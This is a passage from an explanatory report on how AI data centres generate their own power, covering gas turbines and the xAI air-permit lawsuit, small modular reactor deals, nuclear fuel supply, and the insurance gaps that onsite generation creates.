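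Spare turbines don't help if the gas supply fails. The calculation above assumed that machines fail independently, but a fault on a shared pipeline would shut down all seven at once. Batteries at data centres typically last two to four hours, which is too short for a serious pipeline failure. A grid connection gives much better protection, and some operators that generate their own power are considering one purely as backup, although this would put them back in the interconnection queue.

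Crusoe has such a connection at Abilene, but Colossus 2 did not have one in May 2026, when xAI told a court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

The price of gas worries the companies less. A simple turbine burns roughly 10,000 British thermal units (BTU, the unit of heat American suppliers use to price gas) for each kilowatt-hour. If the price of gas rose by $1 per million BTU, electricity from the turbine would cost $10 more per megawatt-hour, and a 100 MW data centre would pay about $9 million more a year. Even a $5 rise would add only $44 million, against revenue of at least $1 billion. This fits Cleanview's finding that developers are willing to overlook inefficiencies that cost them millions.

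Lenoir drew a different conclusion from the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the third major shock to world energy markets in six years. He argued that AI data centres need wind and solar power to protect them from such shocks. The companies' arithmetic is more convincing for a site meant to burn gas for only two or three years than for a permanent plant, whose owner would also be accountable for decades of carbon emissions.

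### Air pollution and permits

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Pallone (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in a letter to Musk that Colossus 1 had at least 16 turbines by 12 June 2024, without air permits. The turbines, with a capacity of 105 MW, made the site the third-largest source of pollutant emissions in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, ahead of a nearby refinery and a power plant.

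The dispute at Southaven is over much larger numbers. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The suit alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Three months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported a count of 59, based on regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. About 94% of Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

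xAI answers that it relied on the state. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines were exempt because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The federal government has backed xAI too. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Department of Defense called the data centre critical to national security.

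Neither argument has stopped the case. On 19 October 2026 the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end it, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its position, but held that the court did not have to follow that position and that the turbines did not qualify for the mobile-source exemption. The ruling matters to other developers because trailer-mounted turbines are one of the main ways to avoid the manufacturers' waiting lists. An air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, so if other courts agree with Brown, bridge power will save developers less time.

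Fines alone may not change a company's plans. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, compared with the average of about $41 million a day that Anthropic pays xAI. In May, the NAACP also asked for an order to switch the turbines off, which would be far more serious.

xAI has made some concessions. Its promise to remove the temporary turbines is part of an agreed order with the Mississippi regulator, and it is fitting its mobile turbines with equipment that converts nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. It also maintains that local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards. That may be true, but it does not settle whether the turbines needed permits, or how much pollution they add for their nearest neighbours.

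The permanent plant has fared better. Mississippi approved it in March 2026, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP in the lawsuit, appealed in April. The state's permit board upheld the approval after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). xAI may have benefited from building at a state border. Pandey and colleagues write that Tennessee could not give the company a permit in time, so xAI turned to Mississippi.

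A developer can avoid much of this trouble by buying fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but almost no other air pollution, and permits are easier to get. Fuel cells cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as turbines.

Texas has been more permissive than the federal court in Mississippi. Its regulators have let data centres start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). The state stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in autumn 2026, then approved about 5 GW within a week in November, bringing the permitted total to about 26 GW. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until new safeguards were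 in place. If she does, developers who still lack permits could have to wait for the state instead of the utility.

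## The case for small modular reactors

A nuclear reactor emits no carbon dioxide or nitrogen oxides while it runs, so a data centre powered by one would avoid most of the disputes over air permits that gas turbines have caused. A reactor also runs day and night in any weather. Google wants carbon-free electricity for every hour of its operations by 2030, and Power Magazine's *TVA Inks First U.S. Utility PPA for Gen IV Nuclear Power* (2025) reports that the company does not expect wind and solar power to be enough.

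Reactors also need little land. Amazon says a planned 960 MW plant in Washington state would cover a few city blocks, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). The zone that needs an emergency plan may be smaller too. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) gives an expected radius of 400 metres for the Xe-100, the reactor Amazon has chosen, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. The zone would cover half a square kilometre instead of about 800, which would make it much easier to put a reactor beside a data centre.

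A developer can add small reactors as a campus grows. Three 80 MW units could supply a 240 MW data centre, with a fourth as a spare, and the owner could order more with the next buildings. A single 1,100 MW reactor would be far too big for the first buildings, and one fault could cut off all the reactor's power.

Nobody can yet build a small modular reactor as quickly as a data centre, and most of the reactor deals that technology companies have announced would send the electricity into the public grid.

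### How the reactors work

Uranium atoms in the reactor's core split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. A coolant carries the heat to make steam, which turns a turbine. The designs differ mainly in the coolant. GE Vernova Hitachi's 300 MW BWRX-300 uses ordinary water, as today's large US reactors do. X-energy's Xe-100 uses helium, Kairos Power uses molten fluoride salt, and TerraPower's Natrium and Oklo's Aurora use liquid sodium.

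The newer coolants allow higher temperatures, and salt and sodium also work at close to atmospheric pressure. Natrium stores some of its heat in tanks of molten salt, so its 345 MW reactor can deliver up to 500 MW for a few hours. More than 200,000 graphite pebbles, each containing about 18,000 coated specks of uranium, circulate through the Xe-100's core. The coatings hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures, which is why the emergency zone is smaller.

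Natrium is slightly too large to count as "small", though people generally discuss it with the other small modular reactors. "Modular" can mean that a reactor is made of factory-built sections, or that a plant has several identical reactors. X-energy, for example, sells the Xe-100 in sets of four or twelve.

### Why the savings come late

A 300 MW reactor needs a control room, guards and a licence, much as a 1,200 MW reactor does. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its output to the power of about 0.6. By that rule, a reactor a quarter of the size costs about 44% as much (0.25^0.6), so each kilowatt of capacity costs about 74% more.

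Factory production is supposed to make up the difference, because workers get faster with practice and the manufacturer can spread the cost of the factory over more reactors. Forecasters usually assume that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number built doubles. If it falls by 10%, the second reactor costs 90% as much as the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%. At that rate, the small reactor would match the large one's cost per kilowatt at about the 38th unit. At 20% it would take only six units, and at 5% about 1,800. These estimates favor small reactors because they assume that large ones never get cheaper.

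Developers therefore want customers to commit to many identical reactors. Google's agreement with Kairos covers up to 500 MW, which would take one 50 MW reactor and then six of the 75 MW commercial version. If costs fall 10% with each doubling of the number built, the seventh reactor would cost about a quarter less than the first. Amazon and X-energy are aiming for more than 5 GW, which would take at least 63 reactors. The 63rd would cost a little over half as much as the first.

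Nuclear power has often failed to follow such a curve. French reactors became more expensive as France built more of them between the 1970s and 1990s. The developers reply that crews built most of each French plant on site and that the designs kept changing, whereas a factory would repeat one design. That is plausible, but no Western factory has yet made enough reactors to show it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, says in its *U.S. Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update* (2026) that both large and small reactors could become cheaper, but under different conditions.

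### The technology companies' agreements

Google signed its agreement with Kairos in October 2024, for delivery by 2035. The first plant, Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is due to start in 2030. In *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power*, Peterson Corio (2025), Google's head of data centre energy, explains that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, will buy the electricity. Through TVA, Google will buy the plant's "clean energy attributes", which let Google count the power as carbon-free. TVA will pay prices that vary by time of day, but neither TVA nor Kairos has disclosed the contract's length or how the parties share the risks.

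Amazon's first project with X-energy is Cascade, which the public power agency Energy Northwest is developing near Richland, Washington. Amazon has the right to buy electricity from the first four reactors, which total 320 MW. Energy Northwest could add eight more and offer their output to Amazon and local utilities, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon updates SMR progress, with new images of proposed plant*. The partners have not disclosed a price, and the only delivery date they have given is the 2030s.

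Amazon has already spent money on Cascade. S&P Global reported that Amazon would pay for the feasibility phase under a two-year deal meant to reduce the project's risks. Amazon also bought shares in X-energy. It describes the 5 GW as a contribution to the US grid by 2039. According to Voltgrid News, X-energy warned investors in its November 2026 filing that Cascade and a second project, with the utility AEP, depend on Amazon's development funding. A change in Amazon's priorities could therefore set back both projects.

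Meta announced agreements with TerraPower and Oklo in January 2026. It agreed to help fund two of TerraPower's Natrium reactors, which could deliver up to 690 MW as early as 2032, and secured rights to the energy from up to six more by 2035. It is also backing a 1.2 GW Oklo campus in Pike County, Ohio, and agreed to prepay for some of the power. The campus would need 16 reactors of 75 MW each, and its first phase could start as early as 2030. Meta said the TerraPower and Oklo plants would supply the public grids that serve its data centres.

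Switch, a data centre company, made the largest announcement but the weakest commitment. In December 2024 it signed a non-binding framework with Oklo for up to 12 GW by 2044, equivalent to 160 Aurora reactors. The companies would have to sign a separate contract for each plant, and they named no sites.

| Agreement | Capacity | First planned date | Kind of payment | Where the power would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
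| Google and Kairos | 50 MW at first, up to 500 MW | 2030 | TVA buys the electricity, Google the clean energy attributes | TVA's public grid |
| Amazon and X-energy (Cascade) | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | 2030s | Development funding, shares and a right to buy power | Public grid |
| Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW at first, up to about 2.8 GW | 2032 | Development funding and rights to energy | Public grid |
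| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1.2 GW | 2030 | Prepayment and development funding | Public grid (PJM) |
| Switch and Oklo | Up to 12 GW | None given | None until the parties sign binding contracts | Not settled |

The maximum capacities add up to about 17.5 GW, but more than two-thirds of that comes from the non-binding framework. Four of the five agreements would feed the public grid, so they are not self-supply in the sense of letting a data centre open without a grid connection. They could still help a grid that is short of generation, but not a developer waiting for a substation.

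Buyers have good reasons to use the grid. A reactor has to stop for repairs, and some designs also stop for refuelling. An off-grid data centre would need a spare reactor or turbines to cover those stops. If a utility or developer runs the plant, the technology company also avoids becoming a nuclear operator and taking on the liability.

### Permits and construction in late 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. The NRC says it did so for NuScale's US460 on 29 May 2025. A utility still needs a construction permit for its site before it can build one, and then an operating licence before it can load fuel.

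By the end of November 2026 the NRC had issued construction permits for four power-producing projects of the kinds that interest technology companies.

| Project | Reactors | Construction permit | Progress | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2, Tennessee | One Kairos reactor, 50 MW | November 2024 | Under construction | 2030 |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | One Natrium, 345 MW | March 2026 | Under construction | 2031 |
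| Clinch River, Tennessee | One BWRX-300, 300 MW | September 2026 | No construction date | After 2030 |
| Long Mott, Texas | Four Xe-100s, 320 MW | November 2026 | Owner has not decided to build | Early 2030s |

None of these reactors would supply a data centre directly. TVA will take the power from Hermes 2 and Clinch River, and the utility Rocky Mountain Power will take Kemmerer's. Long Mott would directly supply a neighbouring chemical works owned by Dow.

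The NRC's construction permits for Hermes 2 cover two test reactors producing 70 MW of heat between them, but Kairos now plans one reactor producing 125 MW of heat, or 50 MW of electricity. The company told Power Magazine that the permits need no amendment and that it will put the new details in its application for an operating licence. The NRC therefore has yet to rule on the larger reactor's operation. Kairos expects to start Hermes 1, a smaller test reactor on the same site that makes no electricity, in 2027, which leaves about three years to apply what it learns to Hermes 2.

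The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has become faster at reviewing reactors. It finished the Clinch River review in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). In March 2026 the NRC also introduced Part 53, a new licensing route that suits designs other than water-cooled reactors. It is due to complete its safety and environmental reviews for two more reactors, at Palisades in Michigan, by March 2027.

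Money now seems to be a bigger obstacle than permission for some of these projects. TVA is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay for Clinch River, and says its customers should not bear the extra costs of a first reactor. Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott in 2027. Cascade is further behind, because Energy Northwest has not applied to the NRC. Long Mott took about 20 months from application to permit. At that pace, even an application filed in January 2027 would not lead to a permit before the autumn of 2028.

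Oklo broke ground on its first plant, at Idaho National Laboratory, in September 2025. The NRC had rejected Oklo's first licence application in 2022 for lack of information, and none of the three construction permits the agency issued for advanced reactors in 2026 went to the company.

No commercial SMR was supplying power in the United States in late 2026. The American Nuclear Society reports in *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* that three experimental reactors, built by Antares, Valar Atomics and Aalo Atomics under a federal pilot programme, have reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction). Antares did so first, at "zero power", which proves that the core works but produces no useful electricity. Russia and China already operate small reactors, but US buyers can't simply order those designs.

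### The 2030 horizon

Howden's estimates of the off-grid power that data centres may need run to 2030. Of the technology companies' agreements, only Google's agreement and Meta's agreement with Oklo have a first date of 2030 or earlier. Hermes 2 would contribute 50 MW, less than 2% of the capacity of the gas engines that Texas has permitted for OpenAI's Frontier campus. Its power will go into TVA's grid, so it would not count as off-grid supply.

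Kemmerer will miss 2030 even on its current schedule, which has fuel loading in 2030 and commercial operation in 2031 (Power Magazine, 2026). The project lost its lead contractor, Bechtel, in September 2026. Bechtel had already placed major orders and begun the foundations, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026) reports that TerraPower is keeping the 2031 date and says construction will continue on schedule while it looks for a replacement.

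Meta's first Natrium reactors could follow as early as 2032. That leaves TerraPower little time to learn from running the earlier one, so Meta would probably have to accept similar mistakes or a later date. For a data centre opening before 2032, the realistic plan is to burn gas first. Blue Energy, a developer in Texas, plans a combined gas and nuclear project and submitted the first part of its NRC application in September 2026.

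### What the electricity might cost

The best-known US attempt to build an SMR ended in 2023. Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of small public utilities, planned to install six NuScale reactors totaling 462 MW at Idaho National Laboratory. By January 2023 the estimated construction cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The expected price of electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. The partners cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had signed up for the power.

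NuScale blamed higher interest rates and more expensive materials, especially steel, which also raised the cost of other big projects. The NRC has since approved NuScale's larger design. But the estimate rose by three-quarters before reactor construction began, so buyers should be wary of prices for other designs at the same stage.

A more recent estimate comes from Darlington in Ontario, where the first BWRX-300 is under construction. In May 2025 the provincial government put the cost of four reactors at C$20.9 billion, including C$6.1 billion for the first and C$1.6 billion for shared facilities. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than the first. Costs would have to fall by nearly 20% with each doubling of the number of reactors built, which is optimistic for a nuclear project.

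The whole Darlington budget comes to about C$17,400 per kilowatt, or roughly US$12,500. If an owner borrowed that sum at 8%, repaid it over 30 years and ran the reactor 92% of the time, the loan would cost about $140 per megawatt-hour. Fuel, staff and maintenance might add $30. The total of about $170 is close to S&P Global's figure of $160 to $170 for onsite gas power. At 10% interest, the total would be about $195.

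These prices would have been too high for the Utah towns, which could buy cheaper electricity elsewhere, but AI companies can pay more. At $170 per megawatt-hour, a data centre's electricity would cost about $1.5 million a year for each megawatt, while Pandey and colleagues estimate that each megawatt brings in $10 million or more in annual revenue. The comparison with Utah is therefore weaker on price than sceptics suggest, but it still applies to the risk of overruns. Utility Dive reports warnings that early plants could cost much more than developers advertise.

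Cost also makes a fully off-grid reactor plant hard to justify. At $12,500 per kilowatt, a spare 80 MW reactor would cost $1 billion, while the same capacity in aeroderivative turbines would cost $136 million to $160 million. An owner would be more likely to keep turbines for backup or connect to the grid.

### Fuel

The BWRX-300 and NuScale's reactor run on ordinary nuclear fuel, in which less than 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits most easily. Kairos, X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo all designed their reactors for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20%. HALEU holds more energy for its size, but few plants anywhere make it. All five of the technology companies' agreements therefore depend on a fuel in short supply.

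TerraPower had planned to get its first fuel from Russia, then the only commercial supplier, but gave up that plan after the invasion of Ukraine. As a result, in December 2022 it postponed Kemmerer's planned 2028 opening by at least two years.

X-energy is building its own fuel factory, TX-1, in Oak Ridge. Voltgrid News reports that the factory will make enough fuel pebbles for 11 reactors. Long Mott and the first phase of Cascade would have eight reactors between them, but a full Cascade plant would bring the total to 16, and Amazon's 5 GW target would require at least 63. X-energy also has to buy enriched uranium for the factory from other companies, whose plants need NRC licence changes before they can supply it.

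The French company Orano plans a large enrichment plant near Oak Ridge, but it will not necessarily help because its design stops at 10% enrichment. Xe-100 pebbles need up to 15.5%, and Kairos's fuel needs 19.74%. Orano would have to build a separate facility later to make HALEU, according to Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026).

The developers mainly answer that government supplies can cover the first reactors while private companies build new enrichment plants. In April 2025 the Department of Energy conditionally promised HALEU to five companies, including Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy's fuel subsidiary. This may be enough to start the first reactors. But the developers expect their costs to fall only after dozens of reactors have been built. Those reactors will need fuel from commercial enrichment plants, and companies will want firm orders before they build those plants.

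## The risks insurers see in self-supply

Onsite generation exposes data centre operators to "new energy risks", according to Lisay's summary of Howden's November report. Howden also found, according to the summary, that power constraints add as much as 72 months to build times and create gaps in insurance cover. Those gaps may be in "behind-the-meter insurance" and "non-damage business interruption" (cover for income lost without physical damage to the insured company's property), which are among the article's keywords.

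Howden is more specific about pollution in *Is the surging data center demand reshaping how businesses look at environmental liability coverage?*, which lists fuel storage and generators as the first hazards, followed by cooling systems, contractors' work, accidents in transport and disposal, and contamination left by earlier users of the site. The list applies to data centres in general, most of which keep diesel generators for backup.

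The 72 months is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical delay. It also measures delay from power constraints, not the time it takes to build a private plant, so it is as much a reason for self-supply as a risk of it. With a delay that long, a data centre that would normally take two years to build could take eight. If a 100 MW site earned the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year that Pandey and colleagues estimate, it would lose $6 billion to $7.2 billion in revenue over the six extra years. Ordinary insurance would not cover that loss, because no damage caused the delay.

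### Taking on a utility's risks

When a power station on the public grid breaks down, its owner pays for the repair and other stations usually make up the lost power. A data centre that makes its own electricity has to arrange both for itself. Brown & Brown, a US insurance broker, lists what the operator takes on, as Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* (2026) reports:

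- generation failure and mechanical breakdown
- interruption of the fuel supply
- fires in battery storage
- environmental liability
- outages that hit the power plant and the computers together

In *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure*, a paper for the same broker, Parikos writes that companies supplying data centres in this way become "quasi-utilities". Unlike utilities, they have no fleet of other plants and cannot ask a regulator to let them recover repair costs from customers. But a data centre on the grid still loses income in a blackout, and utilities seldom compensate customers for that.

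Breakdowns can be expensive because replacement machines are slow to arrive. A 100 MW data centre might have five 25 MW turbines, including one spare. If one fails, the computers keep running. If a fire in a shared turbine hall destroys two, the site is 25 MW short and loses about $275 million a year in revenue. A business interruption policy pays only for a fixed period after the damage, often 12 months, but an aeroderivative turbine can take 18 to 36 months to arrive. If the replacement took 30 months, the owner would bear the last 18 months of the loss, about $410 million, unless it could rent a machine sooner.

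This is why, according to Parikos, insurers want owners to keep critical machines physically apart, and lenders want the period of cover to reflect what the site actually earns. Insurers also ask how a site would manage a "black start" (restarting its generators with no outside power). A grid-connected site can usually restart using power from the grid.

Combining several sources of power adds ways for a site to fail. Gallagher's *Powering the Data Center Boom*, a broker's report with the same title as BloombergNEF's study, warns of cascading failures where a site mixes grid power, onsite generation and batteries. For example, a turbine might trip, leaving the batteries to carry the load while another turbine starts. If the batteries' controls then fail too, the computers lose power even though the site has a working spare turbine.

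The batteries can also catch fire. Allianz Commercial (2026), part of the German insurer Allianz, describes "thermal runaway" in lithium-ion batteries, in which one overheating cell causes neighbouring cells to overheat. Operators increasingly place these batteries in or near server rooms. Insurers often respond by setting a higher deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays) or a lower coverage limit for the batteries than for the rest of the site.

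Pollution cover works differently because the loss is usually somebody else's, as when leaking diesel reaches a neighbour's well. Howden recommends policies that pay for cleanup, legal defence and other people's claims. These suit accidents better than the dispute at Southaven, where the NAACP alleges that xAI ran turbines without permits. Pollution policies commonly exclude violations that managers knew about, and many exclude fines.

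### Wear from swings in demand

Sudden swings in demand during AI training wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems "far sooner than expected", Malik reported for Bloomberg in August 2026. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy works on private power systems for data centres, compared a one-gigawatt data centre to Boston, with as much as half the city switching off and on again within seconds.

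A generator becomes harder to turn when demand rises. Its controls feed in more gas to maintain its speed, then reduce the flow when demand falls. Each cycle twists the shaft slightly and heats and cools the metal, and enough cycles can crack it. Batteries that absorb the swings lose a little capacity as they charge and discharge. A load that swings every ten seconds goes through about three million cycles a year, whereas a gas plant that runs only when demand is high might start a few hundred times.

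Grid-connected data centres also have this problem, since the swings reach their batteries and cooling equipment. But an off-grid site may have only a few generators to share the strain. Malik reports that the swings could also make power grids less stable, so a utility may well insist that a data centre smooth its demand before connecting to the grid.

Insurance helps less here than with fire because equipment breakdown policies typically cover sudden failures and exclude wear and tear. If a turbine shaft snaps after two years of swings, the owner will claim for a sudden failure, but the insurer may attribute it to wear. A maintenance contract with the manufacturer could settle more of these cases than a larger policy would, and Parikos reports that insurers look for such contracts before offering cover. The owner still has to pay for equipment that wears out in five years instead of fifteen.

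### When the power plant is late

Builders can buy delay in start-up cover, which pays for lost income when damage during construction postpones the opening. The policy could pay if a crane drops a turbine and the data centre opens six months late, but it normally pays nothing if the manufacturer delivers the turbine six months late, even though a 100 MW site loses about $550 million of revenue either way. After a late delivery, the builder's best chance of recovering money is to claim compensation from the manufacturer, whose contract will probably limit the amount.

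Developers who order turbines and transformers early to avoid late deliveries may have to store them in someone else's warehouse until the site is ready. A flood at the warehouse could delay a data centre hundreds of miles away. Gallagher warns that long storage and transport make further delays more likely.

Kathryn Burke of Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to run late. Her forecast covers all data centres, so it doesn't show whether self-supplied sites finish later than others, and they could finish earlier if the grid is the main cause of delay. Aon's *Securing Power* also reports that delays in power generation are affecting project schedules and financing around the world.

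Large campuses also open in stages, which complicates the insurance. Joe Peiser, who runs Aon's risk capital business, described the problem in *Data center insurance's next challenges* (Snape, 2026). One building may be earning money while the next is still being built, so it can be unclear where the construction policy ends and the operating policy begins. Some insurers have found that they unintentionally promised two full limits on the same development. A shared power plant makes the boundary harder to draw, because the same turbines may serve both a finished building and an unfinished one.

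### How a ten-day stop can go uninsured

Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025) identifies power failure as one of the main business interruption risks for AI data centres, because they run around the clock. But ordinary business interruption cover, an extension of property insurance, normally pays only when physical damage to insured property causes the interruption. Wood (2026) describes the resulting gap in its headline, *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*.

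A hypothetical off-grid data centre of 100 MW owns its turbines and earns $1.1 billion a year, or about $3 million a day. If its gas supplier closes the pipeline for ten days to fix a fault in the control software, the data centre's batteries run out after a few hours and its computers stop.

The company loses $30 million of revenue. It saves about $1 million on gas for the 24,000 MWh it would have generated, assuming $40 of gas per megawatt-hour. Business interruption cover replaces income less any costs the company avoids, so the insurable loss is about $29 million.

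Ordinary cover pays nothing because neither the data centre nor its turbines suffered physical damage. The company may also have bought contingent business interruption cover, which extends its policy to interruptions that start at a supplier's premises. This usually requires damage there of a kind the company's own policy would cover, but the pipeline is intact. Even when the extension applies, it often has low limits or restrictive conditions (Law360, 2026).

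A company with non-damage cover would be better off. The table uses invented limits to compare four versions of the same ten-day stop. Every policy has a two-day waiting period, during which the company bears its own losses, so none could pay more than eight days' income, or about $23 million.

| Cause of the stop | Cover that applies | Payment | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the data centre's gas intake | Ordinary business interruption | $23 million | $6 million |
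| An explosion destroys the supplier's compressor station | Supplier extension with a $10 million limit | $10 million | $19 million |
| The supplier's software fails | None | Nothing | $29 million |
| The supplier's software fails | Non-damage cover with a $20 million limit | $20 million | $9 million |

Whether the insurance pays can also depend on who owns the turbines. If the data centre buys its power from a separate company with turbines on the site, a broken turbine is the supplier's property. The data centre's ordinary cover may then pay nothing, even though the damage is only a few hundred metres from the computers. For this reason, the first question in a decision chart in McGriff's *As Data Center Demand Accelerates, Utilities Face a New Risk Landscape* is who owns the generation.

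### The limits of non-damage cover

Non-damage policies usually list the events they cover. A policy written for gas shortages might cover a pipeline closure but not a cyberattack on the data centre, and would rarely pay out for a rise in gas prices. Insurers also want to know what sort of gas contract the customer has. An "interruptible" contract is cheaper because the supplier may cut off deliveries when gas is scarce. A company with such a contract would be asking its insurer to cover a risk that the company had accepted in return for a discount.

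Insurers keep the limits on non-damage cover low partly because one event can produce many claims. If a pipeline served ten data centres with $20 million of this cover each, a single closure could cost insurers $200 million. A turbine fire rarely affects more than one customer.

Some brokers offer parametric cover as an alternative. It pays a fixed sum when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without assessing the actual loss. A contract might pay $2 million for each day that gas deliveries to a site fall below half the normal amount. If deliveries stopped for ten days, the company would get $20 million, probably quickly. But if deliveries fell to 55% of normal, it would get nothing, even if it had to switch off nearly half its computers.

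The calculation leaves out other losses. McGriff notes that traditional business interruption cover does not insure fines and penalties, which could include what a data centre owes customers for missing promised service levels. Customers may also leave. If the ten-day stop drove away 5% of the business for a year, the company would lose another $55 million, nearly twice the original loss. Law360 warns that standard policies may stop paying once the site is working again, long before its customers come back.

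### Insurers who each know part of the site

Brown & Brown attributes the gaps to underwriters specialising in either data centres or power stations, when a self-supplied data centre combines the two. Those who insure data centres may not want to cover the risks of a power station, or may not know how to assess them. Those who insure power stations are used to plants whose output is worth perhaps $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour. They may not be ready for a plant whose failure stops an AI business earning more than $1,000 for every megawatt-hour it uses.

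If a faulty onsite generator sends too high a voltage into a data centre and ruins $200 million of chips, the owner may find that no insurer will pay for them. The generator's insurer might accept the claim for a $5 million repair but say the data centre's insurer should cover the chips. The data centre's insurer might then cite a clause excluding damage that begins in the power plant. The owner can avoid this by buying one policy that covers both the generator and the data centre, or by having the wording of two separate policies checked line by line.

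Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026) identifies power as the main difference between insuring data centre construction and insuring the construction of an office or warehouse. The chips, which are the most valuable contents, tend not to be covered during construction, so the building work is fairly familiar to insurers, but it becomes much less familiar when it includes onsite generation.

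Accounts differ on whether there is enough insurance for large data centres. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026) reports the broker Willis's estimate that insurers worldwide could offer up to $15 billion for one large data centre risk. Power Magazine's *Power at Any Cost?* says that a $20 billion campus was almost impossible to insure properly three years ago, but that such projects are a weekly topic in 2026. McDonnell's *Data centers have an insurance problem* (2026), however, describes sceptical insurers as the latest difficulty for developers.

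Parikos of Brown & Brown calls insurance capacity for digital infrastructure "abundant", but the firm's market outlook, according to Captive International, finds that cover for behind-the-meter sites can be scarce, expensive and more restrictive. Both can be true, because an insurer may be keen to cover a data centre but reluctant to cover the power station beside it.

Even $15 billion of cover would not pay to replace everything at the largest sites. Peiser told Snape that developers now propose projects worth $20 billion to $40 billion, and a few approaching $100 billion. Owners don't necessarily need that much cover, since one fire is unlikely to destroy every building on a campus. But if all the buildings share a power plant and it fails, the whole campus could stop earning money even though most of it is undamaged.

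### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Reactors need separate insurance because ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, determines who compensates the public if one occurs. In 2024, Congress extended the law to the end of 2065.

The Act channels claims towards the operator's insurance. People harmed by an accident may have a claim against the operator, the reactor's designer or the maker of a faulty valve, but the same fund pays no matter which of them is liable. Many other countries make only the operator legally liable. After a serious release of radiation in the United States, the companies involved lose most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

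The Act also caps total liability for an accident. Under the rules in force in 2024, the operator of a reactor of 100 MW or more had to buy $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors would have to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the fund would total roughly $16 billion. Neither the operator nor its suppliers would owe the public more than that, although Congress could approve further compensation.

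Many of the reactors that interest technology companies are too small for this scheme. Those from X-energy, Oklo and Kairos all produce 80 MW or less. The operator of a reactor below 100 MW buys a much smaller policy, based on the reactor's size and the population nearby, and the federal government adds up to $500 million. Liability is capped at about $560 million.

A 300 MW BWRX-300 would therefore have a liability cap about 29 times as high as an 80 MW Xe-100, with less than four times the output. The lower cap may be reasonable for one small reactor that holds less radioactive material. It is harder to defend for a site with twelve of them, such as the full Cascade plant, if regulators treat each reactor separately. Somewhat larger designs also benefit, because the law counts reactors of 100 MW to 300 MW on one site as a single reactor for the shared contributions, up to a total of 1,300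 MW. An operator with four BWRX-300s on one site would owe one contribution.

A technology company that only buys a reactor's electricity does not hold the licence, so the operator has the duty to insure. However, the Act does not cover the company's lost income. A ten-day shutdown caused by a faulty sensor is not a nuclear accident, and it leaves the data centre in much the same position as the one whose gas supplier closed the pipeline.

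A further problem for a data centre beside a reactor is that the Act's compensation excludes property at the reactor site that is used in connection with the reactor. After a release of radiation, the owner of a data centre on the same land might have to persuade a court that buying the reactor's electricity did not put its building in that category. No court has had to decide that question, because no commercial small modular reactor is running yet in the United States. The owner's own property policy would probably exclude the contamination.

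### Who wants the cover

Brokers have a commercial reason to emphasise gaps that they can sell policies to fill. Howden's product list includes cover for delayed revenue, pollution, parametric triggers and breaches of service agreements, which together address most of the risks described here. The risks can still be real. The pipeline example depends on how policies normally work, which a customer can check in its own policy wording without trusting a broker. Brokers' commercial interest matters more for claims about how likely such losses are and how much cover a company needs.

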